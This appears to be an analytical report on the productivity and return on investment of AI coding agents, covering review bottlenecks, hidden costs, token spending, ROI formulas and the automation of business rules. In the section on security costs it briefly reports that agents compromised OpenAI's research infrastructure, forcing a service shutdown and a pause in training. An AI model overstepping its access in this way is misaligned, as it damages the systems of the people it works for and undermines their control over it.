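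Companies that sell tools for testing or reviewing code publish much larger datasets, but they benefit if customers believe that AI has created a problem. CircleCI, which runs automated tests for other firms, analysed 28.7 million test runs and related jobs, and Hyrax's *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026) relays the results. Activity on feature branches, the separate copies in which developers work on a change, rose by 15 percent for the median team, while activity on main branches, from which firms release software, fell by 7 percent.

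That pattern is consistent with a bottleneck between writing code and releasing it. CircleCI also found that only 70.8 percent of runs on main branches succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. But a run can fail because of an unreliable test or a broken server as well as bad code. CircleCI also compared one year with the next, without a comparison group of firms that did not use AI.

GitClear, which sells software for analysing code, compared developers who use AI with those who don't. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* summarises the result by saying that the AI users produced roughly four times as much code but delivered about a tenth more value. GitClear's Bill Harding accepts that selection bias explains some of the gain in value, since stronger developers were more likely to be in the AI group.

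Not every seller reports a decline in code quality. Jellyfish wrote, in its summary of an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, that quality did not seem to be suffering. This can be true alongside the later finding that reviewers ask for far more changes, if reviewers catch the additional faults before the code is merged. Lower quality would then lead to more hours of review rather than more bugs in the merged code.

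### Whether the bottleneck is temporary

Optimists reply that firms have sped up one stage and have not yet adapted the rest. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 percent, or about 10 percent a year over five years, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent, or about 35 percent a year. Both simulated results depend on coding continuing to get faster.

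Automated review is the most obvious remedy, and it is spreading quickly. Osmani reports that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the platform involves an agent. But many firms use these tools alongside human reviewers. Slashdot reports that in March 2026, 80 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data used some AI review, yet AI wrote only 23.3 percent of the comments.

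The company with the doubling target went much further and is the clearest case of a firm that automated review and merged far more code. But He and colleagues cannot say how much the automation contributed, because it reached all developers at about the same time. They regard the company as close to a best case and its gain as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

An automated reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47 percent said their organisation relied on agents to review code those same agents had written. Only 14 percent said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. In the same survey, 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software,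 but this result calls for caution because the sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated review.

Better tests could take over part of the reviewers' work, but firms' testing systems can't keep up with the extra code, according to Moritz Plassnig, chief executive of CloudBees, whom Gayton (2026) interviewed for *How agentic coding strains enterprise software delivery*. CloudBees sells software that selects the tests relevant to each change, so that a firm doesn't have to run all of them. Plassnig expects releases to become the next constraint once testing and review speed up. Amdahl's law predicts the same, since the stages that stay slow take up a growing share of the total time.

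Firms can also send reviewers less to read. Woodruff advises developers to generate half as much code and to cap the size of each change. Even a small cut can shorten a queue considerably. In the earlier example, reviewers could check 5 pull requests a day and received 4.6, and each pull request spent 2.5 days in review. Dropping the least useful 13 percent before anyone writes them would reduce arrivals to 4 a day and the time in review to one day. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to do this filtering because engineers' time was expensive, but that they have stopped.

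Written instructions for the agent may improve the code before it reaches a reviewer. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links instructions stored in the codebase with a smaller loss of quality after developers adopt an agent. Teams that write good instructions are probably careful in other ways too, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

### Redesigning software teams

The broadest remedy is to reorganise the whole process around agents. McKinsey, which advises firms on such changes, argues for this in *Beyond the copilot* (Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues, August 2026), which includes a survey of 334 people in product development and engineering. The McKinsey figures that Gross cites, a quarter with a meaningful speed-up and 30 percent with a fall, match the answers of respondents at director level or above. A speed-up counted as meaningful if more than a quarter of a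 respondent's teams had at least doubled their productivity.

Respondents with at least one team that had doubled its productivity named workflow redesign as one of the two main reasons. Relyea and colleagues also say that leading firms have changed job roles, built checks that keep pace with faster work and invested heavily in training.

This evidence has the same weakness as McKinsey's finding about AI high performers, because only respondents who reported success explained it. Selection could even account for the entire pattern. Suppose half of all firms are well run, and 40 percent of those double some team's output whether or not they redesign anything, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Suppose also that 80 percent of well-run firms redesign their workflows and 20 percent of the others do. The success rates are then

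$$\underbrace{0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 34\%}_{\text{firms that redesigned}} \qquad \underbrace{0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 16\%}_{\text{firms that did not}}$$

Redesign appears to double the chance of success although it has no effect at all.

The same problem affects McKinsey's estimate that firms could gain about $0.8 trillion if all engineers caught up with the best fifth. That fifth reported an average gain of 55 percent and the rest about 3 percent, for an overall average of roughly 13 percent. McKinsey assumes that the rest could match the best if their firms worked differently. But some of the best may just have newer codebases or tasks that suit an agent.

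Case studies show that redesigned teams can handle a large volume of code. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, describes a team at A Place for Mom, a US company that helps families find care for older relatives. The team built a new platform using agents from the start and put each change through ten stages of automated review. In ten months it produced 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822. But the team had no old code to work around, and nobody knows what the same people would have built with ordinary methods.

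*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) covers a harder setting, in which one developer directed several agents on existing software at a regulated company. With only one developer, the study can't separate the effect of the new arrangement from that person's skill. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its models. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Because these companies have kept using the models, the interviews can't show how often a reorganisation fails.

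A firm with enough teams can test a redesign by choosing half of them at random to get automated review and a limit on the size of changes. It could keep the same coding agent for all teams and compare how many planned features each group releases over six months. It should also count the pull requests that no human reads, and the faults that customers report during the trial and for several months afterward. Otherwise a team that has stopped checking its code could look like the most productive one.

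## Adding up the costs and working out the return for one deployment

Suppose a firm employs 200 developers at a full cost of $200,000 each per year, or $40 million altogether, and gives all of them a coding agent. In the first year, the agents cost $2.2 million in total, and the developers merge 24 percent more changes. Whether the agents pay for themselves depends on how much of the extra code becomes useful output. All these figures are assumptions. The 24 percent comes from Microsoft's early adopters, and the others are round numbers that a real firm should replace with its own.

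### The full list of costs

| Cost | What it covers | Assumed first-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and tokens | Subscriptions and metered use, at $500 per developer a month | $1,200,000 |
| Integration | One engineer from outside the 200, who connects the agents to the firm's code, tests and documents | $200,000 |
| Training | About nine hours per developer before the rollout | $200,000 |
| Review and rework | Automated review tools, and extra hours for testers outside the 200 | $300,000 |
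| Security | Half an engineer's time, spent limiting what the agents can reach and checking what they install | $100,000 |
| Later upkeep | A reserve for maintaining the extra code in future years | $200,000 |
| Total | | $2,200,000 |

Firms rarely forget the cost of licences and tokens because they get invoices for them. Most of the other costs are staff time, which firms pay for through ordinary payroll without approving it as AI spending, so review, rework and upkeep are the easiest costs to omit. A firm may also count the fee for a training course but not the hours its staff spend on it.

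Supervision is also easy to miss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at how the company's own researchers use agents. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of cases.

Some costs also arrive after the first results. In *How to Prove AI Coding ROI to Your Board and CFO* (Bhartiya, 2026), Ted Julian, chief executive of Flux, says that changes start to take longer three to six months after a team begins generating code with AI, because its capacity for review has not grown with its output. He also warns that rework could wipe out the return. Flux sells software that analyses code for such problems, so he has a reason to stress them, but a firm can check his timing in its own records. If he is right, a three-month pilot would end before the delays show.

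Whether a firm should count the developers' own review hours as a cost depends on how it measures output. If it counts the features that all 200 developers finish, the extra reviewing already lowers that count, so adding the hours as a cost would count them twice. The table therefore includes only testers from outside the group. A firm that instead measures the time saved on writing code has to add every hour of extra review and rework as a cost.

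Security costs are usually modest until something goes wrong. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training models and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Few firms have as much at stake in a single system, but any firm that gives agents access to its code should budget for interruptions.

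The reserve for upkeep is the least certain figure in the table. Suppose the agents add software that would have cost $2.4 million to write by hand, and maintaining it takes 5 percent of that a year for five years. The reserve should then be $600,000, which raises the total cost to $2.6 million. Useless merged changes also need upkeep until somebody deletes them. But agents can do some of the maintenance, and they may do it more cheaply in five years than they do now.

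### What firms are paying

Tinkoff and colleagues report that about 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said running costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. The share was 25 percent in technology companies. High performers, the small group that credits AI with at least 5 percent of EBIT, were about three times as likely as other respondents to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. The agents may still have been a good investment for them, because heavy users are the most likely to reach a spending limit, and a firm that earns a good return on its first million dollars of tokens can be right not to spend a second million.

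Budget overruns seem to be common. Gross cites another McKinsey report, on technology trends, for the claim that most enterprises are exceeding their AI budgets. The data she lists for it include search queries, patents and news articles, none of which would normally reveal a firm's budget, so "most" deserves some caution. An overrun also shows only that a forecast was wrong. A firm that budgeted $1 million and spent $2 million may have found twice as many good uses for the agents, or it may have spent the extra money on runs that achieved little.

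Token costs are hard to forecast because prices are falling while use is rising. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, says the number of tokens firms use has grown faster than the price has fallen. If the price drops to a tenth and a firm uses 30 times as many tokens, its bill triples. Firms also tend to move to the newest model, which may cost as much per token as the last one did when it was new.

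The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the cost of the longest tasks agents can do is rising as fast as the length of those tasks. If agents handle tasks three times as long each year, and the cost per task also triples, an agent costs the same relative to a person as before. It becomes cheaper relative to a person only if cost grows more slowly than task length. Lower token prices do not guarantee this, because a longer task may use far more tokens.

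OpenAI's staff show how quickly use of coding agents can grow without a limit. At the start of 2026 the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August the median was more than $600 a day at list prices, and the top 10 percent used more than $7,000 a day. In November, OpenAI's follow-up to *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median at $2,400. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the recent growth rate from the company's figures. The invented firm has budgeted $100,000 a month for licences and tokens. If its use doubled every month from that level, it would spend the whole year's budget before the end of the fourth month. Few firms will see use grow that fast, but checking a token budget only once a year does little to control spending.

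Flat subscriptions can hide how much computing an agent uses. Peter Steinberger, creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, had a monthly OpenAI bill of $1.3 million for 100 agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is about $13,000 per agent, or $3,000 if he had optimised their use. If each of the 200 developers ran one such agent all year at $3,000 a month, the firm would pay $7.2 million, six times its token budget. Subscriptions cost far less because providers set prices on the assumption that a person is typing at human speed. The provider covers the difference for heavy users, but can stop when the contract comes up for renewal.

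### The return on the example

The gain is the value of the extra useful output, so the return is

$$\text{ROI} = \frac{N w \, g \, p \, v - C}{C}$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers, $w$ the yearly cost of each, $g$ the rise in merged changes, $p$ the pass-through and $C$ the full cost of the agents. The factor $v$ is the value of the extra output divided by what the firm would pay its developers to produce it without agents. Valuing output at payroll cost means setting $v$ to 1.

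Assume first that a quarter of the rise in merged changes passes through to useful output. The firm's useful output then grows by 6 percent, as if it had hired 12 more developers. In millions of dollars,

$$40 \times 0.24 \times 0.25 = 2.4 \qquad \text{ROI} = \frac{2.4 - 2.2}{2.2} \approx 9\%$$

If half of the rise passes through, the gain doubles to $4.8 million and the ROI is 118 percent. The amount left after costs grows much more, from $0.2 million to $2.6 million, because the return is very sensitive to its inputs when the gain is close to the costs.

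The break-even pass-through is the value of $p$ at which the gain equals the cost:

$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{N w \, g \, v} = \frac{2.2}{40 \times 0.24} \approx 23\%$$

Chen and Stratton's November figures imply a pass-through of about 38 percent, which would give this firm an ROI of 66 percent. But the estimated rise in finished work behind the 38 percent was only borderline significant, so the pass-through could also be below 23 percent.

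The omitted costs matter at least as much. If the firm counted only its bill for licences and tokens, it would report a return of 100 percent. If it counted all its costs, the return would be 9 percent, or a loss of 8 percent with the larger reserve for upkeep.

### Changing the inputs

The interval around Microsoft's 24 percent runs from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The table shows the firm's ROI across that range, with the total cost held at $2.2 million.

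| Rise in merged changes | 10% passes through | 25% | 38% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | −74% | −34% | 0% | +32% |
| 24% | −56% | +9% | +66% | +118% |
| 33.7% | −39% | +53% | +133% | +206% |

At a pass-through of one quarter, the uncertainty in Microsoft's estimate alone means the result could be anything from a healthy profit to a substantial loss. The agents pay for themselves across the whole interval if pass-through is one half. Better data on pass-through would therefore help this firm more than another estimate of how much code its developers write.

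Token prices affect only the first line of the cost list. If the bill for licences and tokens halves to $600,000, the total cost falls to $1.6 million, the ROI at a pass-through of one quarter rises from 9 to 50 percent, and the break-even pass-through is 17 percent. If the bill doubles, the total cost rises to $3.4 million, the ROI falls to minus 29 percent, and the break-even pass-through is 35 percent.

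The example also assumes that all 200 developers gain as much as Microsoft's early adopters did. If only 80 of them use the agents, merged changes across the firm rise by 9.6 percent, and the gain at a pass-through of one quarter is $0.96 million. If the firm pays for 80 licences but its other costs stay the same, it spends $1.48 million and loses 35 percent of that. The loss would be smaller if it also trained fewer people.

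The return is higher over a longer period, because the firm pays for most of the integration and training once. If these two items fall from $400,000 to $100,000 a year after the first year and everything else stays the same, the firm spends $6.0 million and gains $7.2 million over three years, an ROI of 20 percent. If the firm also needs time to learn how to use the agents, as the J-curve predicts, the first year is an even worse guide to later ones. However, this calculation assumes a constant token bill, which may not hold over three years.

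### What $2,400 a day would have to buy

At 230 working days a year, OpenAI's median researcher uses

$$2{,}400 \times 230 = 552{,}000$$

dollars' worth of AI. That is 2.76 times the cost of one of the firm's developers. To cover the tokens alone, a $200,000 developer would have to deliver 276 percent more useful output, or nearly four times as much as before. At a pass-through of one quarter, this would require twelve times as many merged changes.

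The invented firm can afford far less. At a pass-through of one quarter, each developer's gain is worth $12,000 a year, and costs other than licences and tokens come to $5,000 per developer. This leaves $7,000 a year for licences and tokens, or about $30 a working day. At a pass-through of one half, the limit is about $83 a day. The firm's assumed budget is $26 a day, so it has little room for growth if the pass-through is one quarter.

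OpenAI may still be spending sensibly. If a researcher costs $1 million a year (another assumption), a 55 percent increase in useful output would cover the cost of the tokens. The value of a research result may also have little to do with the salary of the person who found it. And $2,400 is what an outside customer would pay for a day's use. OpenAI runs the models on computers it already controls, so its true cost depends on what else it could do with them. A day's use would cost it roughly $2,400 in lost sales if customers were waiting for that capacity, but little more than the electricity if the computers would otherwise stand idle.

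The most intensive use costs far more than the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives TechRadar's headline figure for top researchers as $23,000 a day, which would be $5.3 million a person over 230 days. Spending at this level is not a sensible target for ordinary firms, since OpenAI is also testing its own product.

### When payroll cost is the wrong value

Payroll cost is a reasonable starting point because the firm would have to pay it to get the same output without agents. A firm that already employs as many developers as it finds worthwhile presumably expects another developer to bring in roughly what they cost. This reasoning fails in several common situations.

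When developers do not use the time a coding agent saves them, a firm that multiplies hours saved by an hourly wage still counts that time as a gain. Counting finished features avoids this error, because unused time produces no features.

The firm may also keep all its staff and produce more than it can use. If the extra features attract no customers and replace no other spending, the firm has spent $2.2 million and gained no cash, an ROI of −100 percent. To break even in cash through staffing, it would have to avoid paying 11 developers at $200,000 each, or 5.5 percent of the team, and managers who promise such savings should identify those posts.

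New software can also earn much more than it cost. Suppose the extra output includes a better checkout page, and the firm's additional profit is 2.5 times the payroll value of the work. At a pass-through of one quarter, the gain is then $6 million and the ROI is 173 percent. If the additional profit is only half the payroll value, the gain is $1.2 million and the ROI is −45 percent.

It is hard to say in general which of these is more likely. Firms usually do their most valuable projects first, so the extra work tends to be worth less. But agents may also make a project affordable that was too expensive before, and one success can pay for many failures. A finance officer can ask the product managers which planned projects would use the extra capacity and how much they expect each to earn. If they can't name any, payroll cost overstates the value of that capacity.

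A count of merged changes leaves out some benefits. OpenAI's researchers now ask agents for help with technical problems, and fewer of them attend the sessions where other teams helped them in person. One team has stopped holding its sessions and works on improvements instead. The firm should add the hours saved to the gain if people use them for something useful.

### The next dollar of tokens

An ROI of 9 percent is an average over everything the firm spends, so it does not show whether the firm should spend more or less on tokens. That depends on the marginal return, which is what the firm gains from the next dollar it spends on tokens.

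Suppose the firm could cap its spending on licences and tokens at $400,000 or $800,000 a year while its other costs stayed at $1 million. The gains below are assumptions, chosen so that the last row matches the main example.

| Licences and tokens | Total gain | Gain from the last $400,000 | Total cost | Left after costs | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4m | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.4m | $0.1m | 7% |
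| $0.8m | $2.2m | $0.7m | $1.8m | $0.4m | 22% |
| $1.2m | $2.4m | $0.2m | $2.2m | $0.2m | 9% |

The deployment makes money at a spending limit of $1.2 million, but the last $400,000 brings in only $200,000. Cutting the limit to $0.8 million would double the amount left after costs. Cutting it again to $0.4 million would reduce that amount, because the second $400,000 brings in $700,000.

The firm pays for tokens whether or not an attempt succeeds, so the waste is probably concentrated in the kinds of task where agents fail most often. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Estimated success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding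 Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Assume that each attempt uses $50 of tokens and that a developer spends half an hour, worth $54, checking the result. If the developer simply tries again after each failure, the expected cost of one success is

$$\frac{50 + 54}{0.79} \approx 132 \qquad \frac{50 + 54}{0.25} \approx 416$$

The same three-hour task costs the firm $326 when a developer does it by hand. The agent therefore saves money at the higher success rate and loses money at the lower one, with break-even at about 32 percent. This calculation understates the agent's value in some cases, because a failed attempt may leave a useful draft or may be fixable with a little human help. It also assumes that the half-hour check catches every failure.

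A firm can measure the marginal return by giving randomly chosen teams different spending limits for a few months. If teams with $500 per developer a month finish no more work than teams with $300, the extra $200 has no measurable benefit, though small differences will be hard to detect. A firm could also lower the cost of work at which the agents already succeed by sending routine tasks to a cheaper model and keeping the expensive one for tasks the cheaper one fails.

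### The value of a small trial

A firm that is unsure of its pass-through can pay to learn more before it commits. Suppose it thinks 10 percent and 30 percent are equally likely to be the share of the rise in merged changes that passes through to useful output. A full rollout would lose $1.24 million a year at 10 percent and make $0.68 million at 30 percent. On average it would lose $0.28 million a year, so the firm should not go ahead on these terms.

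Now suppose a trial costing $150,000 would reveal which case is true. The firm would then roll out the agents only if the news was good:

$$0.5 \times 0.68 - 0.15 = 0.19$$

Starting with the trial gives an expected profit of $0.19 million in the first year, whereas an immediate rollout would lose money on average. Economists call the difference an option value, because the trial gives the firm the right to expand without obliging it to.

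Real trials are less reliable than this. If the trial pointed to the right answer only three times in four, the firm would sometimes expand when it shouldn't and sometimes stop when it should have expanded:

$$0.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.68 - 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 1.24 - 0.15 \approx -0.05$$

The trial would then cost slightly more than it was worth if its benefits lasted only a year. If the firm kept to its decision for three years and got the same results each year, it would gain about $0.15 million.

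Even three times in four may be optimistic. The two cases correspond to increases in useful output of 2.4 and 7.2 percent. If output varies between developers as much as in the earlier example of a randomised trial, an experiment with all 200 developers, half of them without agents, has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is too wide to tell the two cases apart, and the margin for a trial with 20 people would be wider still.

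A small trial is more useful for learning about costs than about output, because variation in costs is easier to explain. Within a few months the firm can find out how many tokens its developers use, how long reviewers spend on each change and which tasks the agents fail at. It can also check whether the extra changes were for planned features or for work nobody would have missed. The firm should avoid a long contract with a minimum spend, even for a 20 percent discount, so that it can stop paying if it stops using the tool.

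### Checking a vendor's claim

Suppose a vendor says that its agent saves each developer five hours a week. That is an eighth of the developer's time, worth $25,000 over a year of 46 working weeks. For 200 developers, the savings come to $5 million, so the vendor advertises an ROI of 317 percent on a bill of $1.2 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but three corrections make the return negative. If only half the developers use the agent, the gain is $2.5 million. If those developers put only half of their saved time into useful work, the gain falls to $1.25 million. The full cost is $2.2 million, so the ROI is −43 percent. These corrections are also assumptions, but the vendor should be able to replace them with data.

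Vendors' case studies need the same treatment. Julian told Bhartiya about a customer whose new head of engineering used Flux to show the board that work on new features had risen from 9 to 43 percent of engineering effort within a year. A larger share of effort does not show that the firm released more features or earned more from them. The new manager may have caused the rise by changing the team's priorities, and there was apparently no similar team for comparison. The customer also used the data to claim larger tax credits for research. Those credits are a financial gain, but better records could have supported the claim whether or not agents wrote the code.

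Before accepting a figure, a finance officer should check the following:

1. What did the vendor count? For hours saved, ask what the staff did with them. For pull requests, ask how many led to a release.
2. Who stood in for the firm without AI? A chart of one customer before and after the purchase isn't enough, and nor is a comparison of keen users with everyone else.
3. How did the vendor choose its customers? The average across everyone who bought a licence matters more than the best three stories. Ask how many customers cancelled.
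4. Which costs are missing? Go through the full list, and price tokens at the rate the firm will pay after any introductory discount ends.
5. How long did the study last? It should cover at least six months, so that queues for review and later repairs have time to appear. Be suspicious of a good month multiplied by twelve.
6. Where is the money? A cash gain should appear as a lower bill, an unfilled post or extra revenue that somebody can trace to the agent. If it doesn't, record the gain as capacity and leave it out of the savings forecast.
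7. What would make the return zero? Put the firm's own payroll and full costs into the break-even formula, then ask the vendor for evidence that pass-through is higher than the result. A vendor that has never measured pass-through can't know the customer's ROI.

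## The argument that writing business rules as code spreads the gains

Coding agents could raise productivity far outside the software department if firms use them to automate office work. Much of that work consists of applying business rules, which specify what a firm does in a given case. For example, a firm may require a director to approve any invoice above $10,000. A few lines of code can apply that rule by comparing the amount with the limit and sending the invoice to the right person.

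The argument has five steps:

1. Much office work applies rules that somebody could state.
2. A rule written as code costs almost nothing to run and treats identical cases identically.
3. Most such rules have stayed out of code because software was too expensive.
4. Coding agents make software much cheaper.
5. Firms will therefore automate work in accounts, personnel, logistics and other departments that have few developers or none.

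Martin Alderson, a software developer, makes most of this case in a blog post written shortly before 2026. He is sure that every organisation has hundreds of spreadsheets tracking important processes that would work better as proper applications. If an agency charges $50,000 to build one, only the essential spreadsheets are worth replacing, but at $5,000 many more are. Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* uses the phrase "business as software" for seeing a company as a set of workflows and decisions that can be redesigned quickly, though Forrester doubts that many firms can do it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* adds that office workers already work in business applications, spreadsheets and databases, which a coding agent can reach.

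### Why cheaper software is not enough

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI can raise productivity through software. The production effect comes from making software more efficiently, and the use effect from other parts of the economy using more and better software.

Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of costs that AI affects by the average saving, shows how small the first effect is likely to be. Bontadini and colleagues put the production and delivery of software at about 4 percent of GDP in some economies. For the United States they put software at about 6 percent of the nonfarm business economy, including the research behind it. If agents cut the cost of finished software by 20 percent, the gain is

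$$0.04 \times 0.20 = 0.8\% \qquad 0.06 \times 0.20 = 1.2\%$$

This is a one-time rise in productivity, perhaps spread over several years. Counting only coding labour gives a smaller figure. Daniotti et al. (2026) estimate that the United States spends between $637 billion and $1,063 billion a year on it. That is 2.2 to 3.7 percent of 2024 GDP, which was about $29 trillion, so even halving this cost would add less than 2 percent to GDP.

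The theorem covers the use effect too, but the relevant share is then the cost of the office work that new software takes over. Suppose that applying rules by hand accounts for 10 percent of an economy's costs, that firms write a fifth of those rules as code, and that doing so saves 60 percent after they have paid for the software:

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.60 = 1.2\%$$

With these invented figures, the second effect is no larger than the first. It is 3 percent if firms write half the rules as code and 6 percent if they write all of them. The argument therefore depends on the share of rules that firms write as code, which nobody has measured.

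Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the same theorem to AI as a whole. His estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years is roughly the product of three numbers:

$$\underbrace{0.20}_{\text{tasks AI could help with}} \times \underbrace{0.23}_{\text{share worth automating}} \times \underbrace{0.144}_{\text{average cost saving}} \approx 0.66\%$$

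Acemoglu does take new software into account. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the measure behind his first number includes tasks that people could do in half the time if somebody built additional software on top of a language model.

Coding agents should change the second number. It comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated the share of exposed work for which a system would cost less than the workers it replaced. Acemoglu's estimate would rise to 1.3 percent if cheaper software doubled that share, and to 2.9 percent if it made every exposed task worth automating. A much higher estimate would require a larger saving on each task. This is plausible for business rules, because Acemoglu took his saving from experiments in which people worked with an AI assistant, whereas a rule in code can remove most of the labour from a case.

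Anthropic reached a far higher figure by having its model Claude estimate how long people would need for the tasks they bring to it. These estimates produced the 17 percent gain in labour productivity that METR thinks is too high. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, the calculation assumes that workers receive about 64 percent of income. Multiplying the two percentages gives 11 percent over ten years (1.1 percent a year), about 16 times Acemoglu's total. Both estimates multiply a share of tasks by a saving, so the dispute is mostly about the inputs.

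Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. They also attribute half of American productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and the research behind it. ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that period, so this result mostly concerns ordinary software. The result fits the idea that software raises productivity where firms use it, but it cannot prove that software caused the growth, because growth accounting, the method used, infers software's contribution largely from how much firms invested in it and what it earned.

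### When one rule pays for itself

Suppose clerks apply a rule 10,000 times a year, and each case takes 3 minutes of work at $40 an hour:

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{3}{60} \times 40 = 20{,}000$$

The rule costs $20,000 a year to apply by hand. If software could apply it for $10,000 a year in upkeep, the firm would save $10,000 a year. Software that cost $50,000 to build would then pay for itself in five years, and software that cost $5,000 would do so in six months. If upkeep were $20,000 a year, neither would ever pay for itself.

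All this assumes the firm finds a use for the clerks' 500 hours or stops paying for them. It also assumes Alderson's tenfold fall in price. His own example is more modest, a project that used to take a month and now takes a week. At that rate the $50,000 application would cost about $12,500 and pay for itself in 15 months.

The same arithmetic shows how common a rule must be before it is worth writing as code. If the firm wants its money back within three years, the number of cases a year must be at least

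$$n^{*} = \frac{B/3 + U}{2}$$

where $B$ is the cost of building the software, $U$ is the yearly upkeep, and the 2 is the $2 of labour in each case.

| Cost to build | Upkeep per year | Cases per year needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10,000 | 13,333 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 5,833 |
| $5,000 | $1,000 | 1,333 |

Cutting the building cost by 90 percent lowers the threshold by only a little more than half, because upkeep soon becomes the larger expense. Rare rules are worth coding only if upkeep falls too. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns that firms may save on writing code and then spend more on checking it, fixing it and maintaining it for years. Agents can do some of that work, but somebody still has to notice when the tax law changes or a large supplier starts sending its invoices in another format.

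Some historical evidence supports the idea that firms will want more software when it gets cheaper. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, calculates that US software output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025. Total output rose even faster, so firms hired more developers. Bessen compares this with cloth, where falling prices increased demand for more than a century until people had enough clothes.

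Lower prices were only one reason for the growth in software, since smartphones and faster internet connections arrived in the same years. Bessen's figures also include software of every kind, even products such as video games that add to output but don't automate office work.

### Rules that nobody can state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a credit controller may sense from a phone call that a customer is about to stop paying, but be unable to explain how. The economist David Autor named this idea Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers took over bookkeeping, whose steps programmers could write down, long before they could do jobs that call for judgement. Bontadini and colleagues give a similar contrast from the history of AI. Programmers and grandmasters wrote chess knowledge by hand into Deep Blue, which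 beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody managed to write down how people recognise a face.

Firms tried to get around this in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that held hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to check that each customer's order included all the parts it needed. XCON reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But it grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to revise them whenever the products changed.

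When companies built expert systems, getting the rules from specialists was usually harder than writing the code. Specialists gave interviewers the textbook rule and then departed from it in practice, often without noticing. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. If it still holds, the third step of the argument is partly wrong, because cheaper programming does not remove the reasons many rules were never coded.

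Agents may reduce this bottleneck by doing the interviews themselves. Forrester describes a 70-person electronics firm in Hong Kong whose personnel manager spent two hours telling Claude how she handles attendance, leave, onboarding and reporting. Claude turned her account into written requirements and divided them into tasks for a coding agent. The firm had a working personnel system 48 hours later.

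A manager at a small firm may well know every rule in her department, but a bank with 40 branches may have 40 versions of the same rule, and somebody with authority has to choose one before an agent can write it down. Forrester expects large enterprises to struggle because few have a clear view of how their own work gets done. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) treats written procedures and decision rules as a form of capital that firms have to build up before AI pays off. Having to build it first would delay the gains even where the software is nearly free.

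### Exceptions and earlier attempts to automate

A rule that covers 90 percent of cases may save nothing. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are exceptions, such as an invoice in two currencies. The software passes them to a clerk, who needs 15 minutes for each because she first has to work out why the software rejected it.

$$\underbrace{1{,}000 \times \frac{15}{60} \times 40}_{\text{exceptions}} + \underbrace{10{,}000}_{\text{upkeep}} = 20{,}000$$

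At that cost, the firm spends as much as it did when clerks handled every case, so it never recovers even $5,000. If each exception took 5 minutes instead, the firm would save $6,667 a year and recover $5,000 in nine months. A firm should therefore measure how long its exceptions take before it automates the ordinary cases.

Robotic process automation had this problem in the 2010s. It uses programs that imitate a clerk's clicks and keystrokes, for instance to copy an order from an email into the accounts. A firm could automate a task without replacing its old systems, but the program might fail when a button moved or a supplier changed a form. The consultancy EY, which helped firms with such projects, wrote in 2016 that it had seen 30 to 50 percent of first attempts fail.

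Low-code tools were a more direct attempt to make software cheaper. They let staff assemble an application from ready-made forms and steps, with little or no programming. Firms bought plenty of them, which suggests that the demand Alderson describes is real. He also mentions the "perennial promise" that low-code would make developers obsolete, but somebody still had to decide what the application should do, connect it to the firm's data and keep it working after its builder left.

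Agents can do things that neither of these tools could, such as reading an error message and repairing a script after a form changes, or writing a function that no low-code supplier offers. The precedents are therefore weak evidence about how much agents can build. They are better evidence about the remaining costs, because the firm has to agree on a rule and take responsibility for it whichever tool it uses.

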